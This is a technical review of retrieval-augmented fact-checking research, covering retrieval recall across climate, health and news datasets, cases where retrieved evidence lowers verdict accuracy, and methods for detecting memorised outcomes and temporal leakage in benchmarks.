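To compare the wording gap across datasets, Usmanova and colleagues divided the number of words a claim shares with its gold evidence by the number of different words in the two combined. The ratio averaged 0.047 for ClimateCheck, 0.087 for SciFact, 0.093 for AVeriTeC and 0.122 for Climate-FEVER. Short evidence raises the ratio, which inflates the figure for Climate-FEVER, where the evidence is single sentences. SciFact is a fairer comparison with ClimateCheck because both take their evidence from abstracts, and SciFact's ratio is nearly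 twice as high.

Even ClimateCheck probably understates the gap. Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm (2025), in *The ClimateCheck Dataset*, describe how they collected 1,325 claims, two thirds of them from news and other formal sources, and had a Gemini model rewrite the formal ones as tweets. One sentence about the shrinking extent and thickness of Arctic sea ice became a post with exclamation marks and hashtags, but the post kept the words "Arctic", "sea ice", "rapidly" and "thickness". Real posts may keep fewer. The researchers also used BM25 to find the first candidates for gold evidence, so an abstract with no words in common with its claim had little chance of entering the dataset. (The ice-cap post may well have shared a word or two with its abstract before the paraphrase.)

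In the 2026 competition, there was only one claim for which no system found any of the gold evidence. The claim was that NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, has made past temperatures look colder and recent ones warmer. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suspect that the systems failed because climate scientists usually call such adjustments "homogenisation", a word that does not appear in the claim.

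The problem also occurs outside climate. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) sets the task of finding the paper behind a post such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", which gives neither title nor authors. In the 2025 round, which used posts about COVID-19, BM25 scored 0.43, and *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) reports a gain of 0.15 with a pipeline that re-ranks the results.

*Out of Style* (2025) tested how changes in a question's formality, readability, politeness and grammar affect systems that answer from retrieved documents. The changes hurt these systems more than models that answer from memory, probably because retrieval errors carry over into the answer. Larger models, re-ranking and HyDE did not reliably solve the problem. In HyDE, a model drafts a hypothetical answer and searches with that instead of the question.

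### Nine systems on four datasets

Usmanova and colleagues ran nine systems on AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and Climate-FEVER, and scored retrieval and verdicts separately. Five of the systems take only the claim as input: a random guesser, two logistic regression classifiers that use word counts, and two fine-tuned language models, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B ran both with and without evidence from BM25. The other two, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, came first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition and use their own retrieval methods.

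The first table gives each retriever's recall at five for the gold evidence. For AVeriTeC, a result counts as a match if its wording is close enough to one of the annotators' question-and-answer pairs.

| Retriever | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
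| AIC CTU | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The two competition systems, which compare meaning, do far better than word matching on SciFact but worse on AVeriTeC. No method finds more than 12% of the gold evidence on ClimateCheck.

Training on examples from the domain helps a lot. In the ClimateCheck competition, which uses the same corpus but a different selection of test claims, the system by Ehrhart and colleagues reached a recall of 0.44. They fine-tuned five re-ranking models on ClimateCheck's training claims, including difficult examples with irrelevant abstracts that an untrained re-ranker had rated as relevant, and then merged the five rankings. The result is better than it sounds, because the test claims have about six relevant abstracts each on average and five results can't cover them all. But the system may have benefited from using BM25 followed by a re-ranker, since the dataset's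 creators found the gold evidence the same way.

Recall does not count relevant abstracts that annotators never judged. Abu Ahmad and colleagues therefore used an automatic measure to assess the unjudged abstracts. The entry with the lowest recall, 0.09, scored highest on this measure, and more than four of its five abstracts per claim were unjudged. But the measure counts only the best unjudged abstract for each claim, so an entry with four unjudged abstracts has more chances of a high score than an entry with two.

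The second table shows macro-F1 for the verdicts.

| Verifier | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | None | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression (TF-IDF) | None | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | None | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 70B | None | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 70B | BM25 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
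| SANCTUARY | Its own retrieval | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AIC CTU | Its own retrieval | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

SANCTUARY falls from 0.70 on SciFact to 0.31 on ClimateCheck, slightly below random guessing. Logistic regression reaches 0.59 there without seeing a single abstract.

Some of the ClimateCheck scores are inconsistent, though. If every claim gets a verdict, accuracy is a weighted average of the F1 scores for the individual labels, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Usmanova and colleagues report an accuracy of 34.5% for Llama 70B with BM25 evidence, but label scores of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.42. Those label scores average 0.50, while the table lists a macro-F1 of 0.32. SANCTUARY's average 0.51 but its listed macro-F1 is 0.31, and AIC CTU's average 0.41 but its listed macro-F1 is 0.29. If the label scores are right, retrieved evidence slightly improved Llama 70B's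 macro-F1 on ClimateCheck, but all three systems would still score below logistic regression.

Logistic regression, given only the claims, beat random guessing by 27 points on ClimateCheck, compared with 6 to 15 on the other datasets. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this to wording that predicts the label, as in FEVER. But they count 3,199 claims in ClimateCheck, which has only 958 different ones, so most claims must appear several times with different abstracts. If copies of the same claim ended up in both the training and test data, the classifier could also have scored well by learning each claim's usual label, which wouldn't help it with new claims.

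### When retrieved evidence makes verdicts worse

Usmanova and colleagues ran the two Llama models with and without BM25 evidence. The model and the prompt stay the same, so the comparison is a direct test of what retrieved evidence does. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they added the evidence.

| Dataset | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | +21.6 | +6.8 |
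| SciFact | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| ClimateCheck | −24.4 | −19.4 |
| Climate-FEVER | +3.9 | +20.1 |

The gain of 20 points on Climate-FEVER starts from a very low score. Without evidence, Llama 70B labeled more than 85% of the claims refuted and got 24% right. That score understates the model's knowledge of climate. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, asked the same model to sort Climate-FEVER's supported claims from its refuted ones without evidence, and it got 83% right. Their test had two labels instead of four and used each claim once instead of repeating it for each of its evidence sentences.

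One possible cause of the losses on ClimateCheck is that retrieved text can mislead a verifier, especially if it is on the right topic. In an example from AVeriTeC, the claim is that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The retriever returned a snippet with a figure of 70% from another arm of the trial, and the verifier answered "refuted".

The other possible cause is the scoring. The prompt tells the model to answer "not enough information" when the evidence is insufficient. If the gold abstract supports the claim but the retriever returns an unrelated one, this answer follows the instructions but counts as an error. ClimateCheck is especially prone to this because it labels claim-abstract pairs, and a different abstract may need a different label.

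The ClimateCheck competition avoids the problem by scoring only the pairs that annotators judged. With this scoring, Ehrhart and colleagues achieved a weighted F1 of 0.74 by prompting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without fine-tuning it on the task. They told it to rely only on what the abstract states and to choose "not enough information" when uncertain. A prompted model can evidently interpret climate abstracts fairly well when its answer is scored against a label for the same abstract.

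Mistakes remain even then. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that this system labelled 27% of the "not enough information" pairs "supports", and that another entry did so for 48%. "Refutes" was the hardest label to get right, most of all for claims that climate science is unreliable or that climate policies won't work. An abstract that reports a measurement rarely addresses such claims, so better retrieval from the same corpus may not help.

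### Claude Opus 4.8 with good and bad evidence

Usmanova and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck. They gave it the same prompt with no evidence, with passages retrieved by TF-IDF, or with gold evidence. In another test, it could request a second search. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the number of correct verdicts using Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

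| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% (70–89%) | 69.1% (56–80%) |
| Retrieved once | 38.1% (27–50%) | 60.0% (47–72%) |
| Second search on request | 47.6% (36–60%) | 56.4% (43–69%) |
| Gold | 87.3% (77–93%) | 70.9% (58–81%) |

On AVeriTeC, retrieved evidence reduced the number of correct verdicts from 51 with the claim alone to 24, far more than chance could explain. The second search also left Opus well below its claim-only result there. The other comparisons with the claim-only results are less clear. On ClimateCheck, the drop from 38 correct verdicts to 33 could be due to chance. Gold evidence added four correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck, too few to show that even perfect evidence improved on the claim alone.

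Usmanova and colleagues attribute the 49-point gap between retrieved and gold evidence to retrieval, since the model was the same throughout. The evidence did cause the gap, but Opus wasn't missing information it needed, because it could judge four claims in five correctly without any evidence. (Some of that accuracy may come from memory of the original fact-checks, which were published years before the model was released.) Either irrelevant passages misled it, or it followed the instruction to judge by them and answered "not enough information". The published accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two.

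Llama 70B's improvement on AVeriTeC makes the second explanation more plausible. Its accuracy rose by 7 points even though its evidence came from BM25, which found slightly less of the gold evidence than TF-IDF did. A stronger model that follows instructions more strictly could do worse with the same poor evidence. If so, the remedy would be a prompt or scoring rule that separates "these passages don't settle the claim" from "I can't judge the claim".

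### Health claims and the wrong collection

A larger study of health claims shows that the harm depends on whether the source collection suits the claim. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested verifiers on 1,752 claims from five datasets, giving them either no evidence, abstracts from PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), or gold evidence. Fine-tuned classifiers averaged a macro-F1 of 0.55 without evidence, 0.39 with retrieved abstracts and 0.69 with gold evidence. Models prompted to give only a label scored 0.33, 0.34 and 0.65.

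To measure how much of the benefit of gold evidence a retriever recovers, Deka and Singh compare the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the correct label:

recovery = (p_retrieved − p_claim) / (p_gold − p_claim)

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 from the claim alone, 0.8 with gold evidence and 0.6 with retrieved evidence, recovery is 0.5, because retrieved evidence gives half the gain that gold evidence does. A negative value means that retrieval moved the classifier away from the correct label. Recovery is averaged over the claims for which gold evidence helps, with each value limited to between −1 and 1.

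| Dataset | Average recovery | Prompted models, no evidence (macro-F1) | Prompted models, retrieved evidence (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| SciFact | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| HealthVer | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| HealthFC | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| PubHealth | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Retrieval works best for PubMedQA and SciFact, whose claims derive from research papers. PubHealth contains claims from news and fact-checking sites, and a paper about the same disease often doesn't address them. On HealthFC, retrieved abstracts hurt the classifiers but helped the prompted models, so the effect also depends on the verifier.

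On SciFact, the retriever never placed the original source paper in its top ten, yet retrieval clearly helped. Perhaps other papers report the same findings, or the paper identifiers in the two collections did not match. Either way, low recall of the gold documents does not prove that a verifier lacked useful evidence.

Deka and Singh recommend selective retrieval, which means searching only when it is likely to help. Using retrieved evidence only for PubMedQA and SciFact raised the classifiers' average from 0.55 to 0.57 and the prompted models' average from 0.33 to 0.38. They chose those two datasets by looking at the test results. A working system would have to decide in advance, so it would probably gain less.

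### Is retrieval the main limit?

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that better retrieval would improve verdicts more than a better verifier would. Their main support is that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 14 points on AVeriTeC, 18 on SciFact, 15 on ClimateCheck and 22 on Climate-FEVER. For Llama 8B, the gains were 16, 19, 14 and 20 points, respectively.

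On three of the datasets, gold evidence improves scores more than a bigger model does. With BM25 evidence, Llama 70B beats Llama 8B by only 1 point on SciFact, 6 on ClimateCheck and 1 on Climate-FEVER. But on AVeriTeC it beats Llama 8B by 18 points, more than gold evidence adds for either model.

The comparison between the two competition systems also suggests that retrieval is not the only limit on accuracy. AIC CTU found more of SciFact's gold evidence than SANCTUARY did, but its verdicts were 57% accurate against SANCTUARY's 70%. SANCTUARY groups related sentences into units before judging them, which may make the evidence easier to use. On ClimateCheck, adding the 15-point gain to Llama 70B's accuracy with BM25 evidence gives about 50%, so even perfect retrieval would leave it below the 54% it reached with no evidence. However, the accuracy figures for this dataset are doubtful.

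Gold evidence can also be easier to use than a correctly retrieved document. In AVeriTeC, it consists of questions and answers that annotators wrote while investigating the claim, so they have already done much of the reading. Some of the gain from gold evidence therefore comes from the annotators' summaries rather than from finding better documents.

Another way to isolate reading is to give the verifier the right document. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) did this with 2,035 scientific and clinical claims in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs for Scientific Claim Verification*. The system picks the five most relevant sentences from each claim's known source document. In a tuning set, these included at least one gold sentence for 94% of the claims. Given the selected sentences, Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, reached a macro-F1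 of 0.79 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.72. In the study by Usmanova and colleagues, the same Llama model scored 0.41 on SciFact with evidence BM25 retrieved from the whole collection.

This supports the view that finding the document is the harder step for scientific claims, but the new benchmark is easier in another way. All its "contradict" claims come from SciFact, and all its "not enough evidence" claims come from CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research. It therefore doesn't test whether a model can distinguish these two labels among claims of the same kind, which verifiers often fail to do.

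Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also report a score of only 0.32 for an entailment model that judged each sentence separately. Much of the low score is due to their decision rule, which compares the evidence for support with the evidence for contradiction and answers "not enough evidence" only if neither makes up 52% of the total. The model could therefore hardly ever give that answer, although it was correct for half of the claims.

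Labelling errors make small differences between verifiers hard to measure. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 wrong verdicts. Both models classed 38% of the verdicts as labelling mistakes or matters of interpretation, but they agreed on only 72% of cases overall, and one of them, Opus 4.8, was also a verifier in the study. The researchers treat differences below about 5 points as noise. The gains from gold evidence are well above that threshold, but AIC CTU's lead over SANCTUARY in accuracy on Climate-FEVER is less than 1 point.

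### Longer evidence and repeated searches

Retrieving more documents makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but also gives the verifier more irrelevant text to read. On SciFact, TF-IDF found 22% of the gold evidence in its top five results and 81% in its top twenty.

Bernardelle and colleagues measured how extra text affected the accuracy of five open models. They placed gold evidence at eleven positions, from the beginning to the end, in prompts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The rest of each prompt was text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Accuracy generally fell as the prompts grew longer, and it was lowest with the evidence somewhere in the middle.

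Placing evidence in the middle of a long prompt can lower accuracy by more than the evidence raised it. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia content, Qwen2.5 7B was 62% accurate without evidence and 82% accurate with gold evidence alone, but 52% accurate when the same evidence was halfway through the longest prompt. Llama 70B also reached 82% with gold evidence alone, and its worst result with the evidence in the middle was 71%. On Climate-FEVER, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 79% to as low as 33%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, which suggests that the long prompt pushed the model towards one label.

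Newer models did better, and Qwen3 32B on average stayed above its claim-only accuracy at every position and length. But both Qwen3 models did worse at 4,096 tokens than at 2,048 and then partly recovered at 8,192, so a verifier's performance at one length is a poor guide to its performance at another.

An article about llamas is obviously irrelevant to most claims, so the experiment tests the effect of diluting evidence with irrelevant text. It shows little about the effect of passages that are on the claim's subject but don't settle it, and a real search returns many of these. Putting the strongest evidence at the beginning or end of the prompt is an easy precaution, provided the retriever can identify it.

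A verifier can also search again when the first results are poor. Usmanova and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.8. After reading three passages, the model could either give a verdict or request another search, which returned eight passages. It searched again for 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the 55 ClimateCheck claims. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts rose from 24 to 30, still far below the 51 it got right with no evidence. On ClimateCheck, the number fell from 33 to 31, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

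The gain was small partly because Opus seldom requested another search. With a single search, it got 39 of the AVeriTeC claims wrong. If its first-round verdicts were similar, it gave a wrong answer on at least 23 claims without requesting another search. The test also allowed only one extra round, so it does not represent agents that search many times and open pages themselves. Another search with the same word-matching retriever can find an abstract about glacier mass loss only if the new query uses words from that abstract.

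## Claims and evidence from a different time

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81% on AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, which casts doubt on every test that uses old claims. A model may already know whether an old claim is true because its pre-training data included later reports. A retriever may also supply post-claim evidence, meaning documents published after the claim appeared. Both can raise a verifier's score on old claims, but neither helps with new ones.

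*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory to illustrate the problem. Facebook recorded its policy on such claims in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a page it kept updating. On 8 February 2021 Facebook listed the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured" among those that health experts had debunked, and began removing posts that made it. Lu and Setiawan date the removals to April 2020, when the page first appeared. Facebook stopped removing the posts on 26 May 2021, citing ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus. *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (Reuters, 2021) reports that President Biden had just ordered aides to look into the question.

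The claim did not change between February and June, and Facebook did not declare it true when it reversed the ban. New interest in a laboratory leak was not proof that the virus was manufactured, since a virus can escape from a laboratory without being made there. But a fact-checker relying on health agencies in February had good reason to label the claim "refuted", while one reading about the new investigations in June had reason to choose "not enough information". A benchmark that stores a single undated label for this claim would count one of these verdicts as wrong.

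### Hiding the names in a claim

Lu and Setiawan tested for memorised outcomes with entity masking, which replaces the names, places and dates in a claim with placeholders. They asked Qwen3-14B to judge AVeriTeC claims true or false from its own knowledge, first in their original wording and then masked. They reasoned that a model judging the content should give similar verdicts both times, whereas a model recalling a particular event needs the names.

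The test used the 2,554 supported or refuted claims in which software found at least one name. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | Original claims | Masked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims judged true | 345 of 819 (0.421) | 107 of 819 (0.131) |
| Refuted claims judged false | 1,468 of 1,735 (0.846) | 1,625 of 1,735 (0.937) |
| All correct verdicts | 1,813 of 2,554 (0.710) | 1,732 of 2,554 (0.678) |
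| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 |

With masking, the model judged 238 fewer supported claims correctly and 157 more refuted ones. The net loss was only 81 correct verdicts, or about 3 points of accuracy, even though the model now missed most of the true claims it had recognised before. Its accuracy on masked claims was about the same as if it had answered "false" every time.

Masking makes a claim harder to check regardless of what the model has memorised, so Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on a model that could not have memorised the outcomes. GPT-2-XL, an old OpenAI model, was trained on web text collected up to December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Its recall on supported claims rose under masking, from 0.394 to 0.686. The recall of Microsoft's phi-4, whose training data covers the period, fell from 0.277 to 0.039, a drop like Qwen's. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen's drop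 comes from memorised outcomes.

GPT-2-XL is a poor control, however. It judged 60.6% of the original claims correctly, fewer than the 67.9% it would have got by always answering "false". Because it can hardly do the task, its results are little guide to how a capable model reacts when a claim loses its details. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found in forecasting tests that comparison with a much weaker model can make memorisation look larger than it is.

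The placeholders may also have pushed Qwen towards "false". Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, considered replacing names with labels such as "Variable 1" and found that models then leaned towards calling the statement fake. Masking can also make a claim odd, as in one of Lu and Setiawan's own examples. The original claim was that Russia had developed a vaccine to fight COVID-19. The software mistook COVID-19 for a person, so in the masked version an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. Qwen's probability for "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but a human reader who knew nothing about the events of 2020 might well have rejected the masked claim too.

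Lu and Setiawan tried to rule out a general drift towards "false" by comparing supported and refuted claims. Masking lowered Qwen's average probability for "true" by 0.279 on supported claims and by 0.089 on refuted ones, and they argue that a general drift would have lowered both equally. But Qwen initially gave "true" a much higher probability on supported claims, so that probability had further to fall. Masking removed 69% of the "true" verdicts on supported claims and 59% of those on refuted claims. If it had removed 59% of both, recall on supported claims would still have dropped to 0.17. Most of the drop in recall is therefore consistent with a general shift away from "true" on masked claims.

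Even the part that depends on memory may not reflect hindsight, because masking a politician's name keeps the model from using information about that person from before the claim as well as after it. The experiment is convincing evidence for the narrower point that accuracy can barely change while a verifier stops recognising true claims.

### Evidence published after the claim

To measure the effect of documents published after a claim, Lu and Setiawan needed to know when each piece of evidence appeared, which AVeriTeC does not record. They looked for a date in the page's web address and then in its metadata. If they found none, they used the date on which the Internet Archive saved a copy. A copy saved before the claim proves that the page already existed, but one saved afterward leaves the publication date uncertain, since the page may have been online for years. They found a trustworthy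 publication date for 2,232 of 5,565 evidence answers, and 419 of those (19%) were later than the claim.

After removing evidence from fact-checking sites, they gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence per claim. These came either from everything left in the dataset or only from material that could be shown to have existed when the claim appeared.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy with earlier evidence only | Accuracy with all evidence | Gain in points |
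|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence dated before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some evidence dated before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

Hindsight can account for only part of the overall gain of 6.3 points. For the claims in the first row, the model had no evidence in one condition and up to five answers in the other, so the 9-point gain includes the ordinary benefit of having evidence. The model had evidence in both conditions only for the claims in the second row. Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1-point gain on these claims as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight in the strict sense, because their filter also discards pages that were merely undated. These claims are 46% of the total, so they contribute 1.4 of the 6.3 points.

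Undated pages made up a large part of what the filter removed. Among the top five results from the full AVeriTeC collection, 7.7% had a reliable date after the claim. Another 40.1% had only a late archive copy, and 20.2% had no date at all.

The same experiment on QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers, produced a gain of 0.05 points on 5,537 claims, indistinguishable from zero. The experiment changed very little of the model's evidence, because 91% of what it received from the full collection already predated the claim. For 70% of the claims, the two conditions supplied exactly the same evidence. The share of evidence reliably dated after the claim was 5.8%, not far below AVeriTeC's 7.7%. One explanation for the different results is that much of AVeriTeC's gain came from putting back undatable pages, some of them probably older than the claim. The comparison is rough because most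 QuanTemp++ dates come from web addresses and search snippets.

Lu and Setiawan cite research in which search engines returned pages from after the cutoff date despite a date filter. A developer who wants to recreate what a fact-checker could have read at the time therefore has to check each page's date separately.

### Removing memorised outcomes from a classifier

Filtering documents by date does not remove the knowledge already stored in a model's weights. Lu and Setiawan tried two ways of limiting that knowledge in a small classifier built on Qwen3-14B. They left Qwen unchanged, compressed its internal activity for each claim into a short list of numbers, R, and trained the classifier to predict the verdict from R.

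Their first method was simply to make the list shorter. The second was to add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = classification error + λ · I(R; K | E)

K is a numerical summary of how events turned out, which the researchers derived from a model's short account of the fact-check article. E summarises the evidence. The last term estimates how much information R contains about the outcome beyond what is in the evidence, and λ sets the weight of this penalty in training.

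They measured leakage separately, after training. One simple model predicted K from R and E, and another predicted it from E alone. Leakage is the difference between their R² values (the share of variation in K that a model predicts). A leakage of 0 would mean that R adds no information about the outcome.

| Length of R, no penalty | Macro-F1 on AVeriTeC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 numbers | 0.607 | 0.168 |
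| 2 numbers | 0.577 | 0.046 |
| 1 number | 0.512 | 0.029 |

Shortening R from eight numbers to two removed almost three quarters of the leakage and lowered macro-F1 by 0.030. A light penalty on the eight-number version reduced leakage by 0.039 and macro-F1 by 0.019, so it removed about half as much leakage for each point of macro-F1 lost. On QuanTemp++ with evidence, shortening R to one number cut leakage from 0.015 to 0.008 without lowering macro-F1, while the penalty cut leakage by only 0.002 and lowered macro-F1 by 0.024. The penalty did well only on QuanTemp++ claims without evidence. Lu and Setiawan think most of the outcome information is in parts of R that the classifier doesn't use, so shortening R removes it with little loss in macro-F1.

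A shorter list predicts almost anything less well, though, so the lower figure does not show that hindsight in particular has been removed. The outcome summaries also contain hints about the label. The researchers told the model that wrote them to avoid verdict words and negations, but 41% of the summaries contained at least one, and summaries for refuted claims were three times as likely to contain one as those for supported claims. Part of the measured leakage is therefore the verdict itself, which the classifier is supposed to predict.

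The two sources of hindsight can also hide each other's effects. The original classifier made little use of evidence, so post-claim documents barely affected it. When Lu and Setiawan cut R to two numbers, the gain in recall on supported claims from post-claim evidence grew from 1.5 to 5.4 points, and with stronger penalties it reached 9.7. These figures vary considerably between training runs, but both methods increased the gain. Knowing the dates of the evidence therefore matters more when a classifier relies less on memory.

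### LiveFact's three dates

Using new claims avoids most of the work of reconstructing the past. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that they plan to update every month with claims about current news. The first edition covers 737 events from November 2025 and contains 4,392 claims, split almost equally among "real", "fake" and "ambiguous".

For each event, the researchers collect three sets of search results, with cutoffs three days before the headline, on the day itself and three days after. The stored evidence contains only page titles, source names and publication times. A verifier judges each claim once with each set, and the researchers score each verdict against two answer keys. In classification mode, the correct answer is the claim's final label, whatever the cutoff. In inference mode, it is the label that the evidence available by the cutoff can justify,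 so a true claim counts as "ambiguous" until someone reports the facts.

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The day itself | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

Xu and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives accuracy for six of them and, for comparison, the score from answering "ambiguous" every time.

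| Model | Final label, three days before | Final label, three days after | Label justified by the evidence, three days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3% | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8% | 81.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9% | 81.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 69.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 50.2% | 78.7% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5% | 33.5% | 84.2% |

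Qwen3-235B had the highest average over all dates and measures, 72.4%, but gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were within a percentage point of it. The models differed much more in how they handled missing evidence. Llama 3.3 70B kept answering "real" or "fake" three days before the event, when the evidence could settle only 16% of the claims. GPT-5.2 usually answered "ambiguous" instead, and had the best macro-F1 on the early evidence, 0.64, compared with about 0.30 for always answering "ambiguous".

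Xu and colleagues measure awareness of uncertainty by subtracting the first column from the third. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap, 38 points, but it got only half the claims right once the evidence was available. Answering "ambiguous" every time would produce a gap of 51 points. A large gap therefore shows that a model is cautious, but not that it can tell when caution is no longer needed.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote LiveFact's claims from the headline and the collected evidence, with separate instructions for each label. The researchers then reviewed each claim at least three times. For "ambiguous" claims, the instructions recommend attributing a private motive to a public figure, linking two real events as cause and effect, or adding a small unrecorded detail. A verifier could learn to recognise these techniques, as verifiers trained on FEVER learned to recognise negation.

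The results suggest that models use something besides the evidence. A verifier that judged every claim perfectly from the early evidence would match the final label about 49% of the time, because most claims that later proved real or fake could not yet be decided. Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.1 all scored higher. They may have relied on plausibility, general knowledge or the way o4-mini writes fake claims.

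The boundary between "fake" and "ambiguous" also depends partly on how the claim came about. One fake claim is that a leaked bulletin shows stranded Chinese astronauts have used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. An ambiguous one about the same mission is that China delayed a docking by 45 minutes to make it coincide with the evening news. Headlines might neither support nor contradict either claim.

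### A score for memorised names

Each monthly edition of LiveFact will age, and later models may train on it. To detect this, Xu and colleagues use a method from the earlier SSA study, which replaces names with invented ones instead of placeholders. "Trump" becomes "Wannetta", for example, and the background text supplied with the claim introduces Wannetta as an American politician. In LiveFact the evidence changes in the same way, so the correct verdict stays the same. The score combines two measurements:

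contamination score = Δ × overturn rate × 100

Δ is the fall in performance after the swap, and the overturn rate is the share of verdicts that change. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and 20% of verdicts change, the score is 0.10 × 0.20 × 100, or 2. In the SSA study, the score rose almost in step with the amount of test material researchers had deliberately added to the training data of nine models.

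Xu and colleagues repeated this check on LiveFact by fine-tuning models on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were LiveFact claims with their answers.

| Model | Training | Δ (points) | Overturn rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Original | 4.9 | 1.5% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-30B | With LiveFact answers | 15.2 | 34.0% | 5.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 1.5 | 5.3% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With LiveFact answers | 13.5 | 39.2% | 5.30 |

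The table omits the original version of a third model, Qwen3-4B, because its published results duplicate those of another model. The overturn rate of 1.5% for the original Qwen3-30B can't be right. Its accuracy on the latest evidence fell from 77.0% to 71.4% after the swap, and a fall of 5.6 points requires at least 5.6% of the verdicts to change. With a rate of 5.6%, the score would be 0.27, still far below 5.18, so the method does detect heavy contamination.

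Light contamination will be harder to detect. After fine-tuning on the answers, Qwen3-30B scored 99.9% on the original claims and 84.8% on the renamed ones, 13 points higher than its score on renamed claims before fine-tuning. Some of that improvement may come from general skill at the task, but the model could also have recognised claims from the words around the names. If so, swapping the names detects only part of what it memorised.

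Δ can also miss changes that cancel out, because it is a difference in overall performance. Entity masking in Lu and Setiawan's experiment changed at least 395 verdicts, or 15.5%, but lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. By this formula, the minimum score would be 0.49, even though recall on supported claims fell by more than two thirds. Reporting recall for each label alongside the score would reveal this shift.

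### Does a drop after the training cutoff show memorisation?

An easier test compares a model's accuracy on claims from before and after its training cutoff. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was 70.1% accurate on claims from before 2024 and 48.7% accurate on claims from 2025. Such a drop can have several causes. Researchers often interpret it as a sign that the model had memorised answers to the older claims, but a model also has less background information about recent events, and the later claims may be harder or have a different mix of labels.

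Zhang and Stadie showed that the comparison can wrongly suggest that a model saw the answers in training. They gave five leading models forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's training cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data. They scored each forecast by how much closer it came to the outcome than the crowd's forecast did. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. The older questions were closer to the world the models had learned about, and that alone was enough to produce the pattern.

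They also proved that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. The error that a test observes is

observed error = honest error − benefit of memorised outcomes

where honest error is what the model would have made with only legitimate knowledge. After the cutoff the last term is zero. Before it, the test reveals only the left-hand side, and a small error may mean either that the model knew the period well or that it had read the answers. Many combinations fit the same scores, including one with no memorisation at all.

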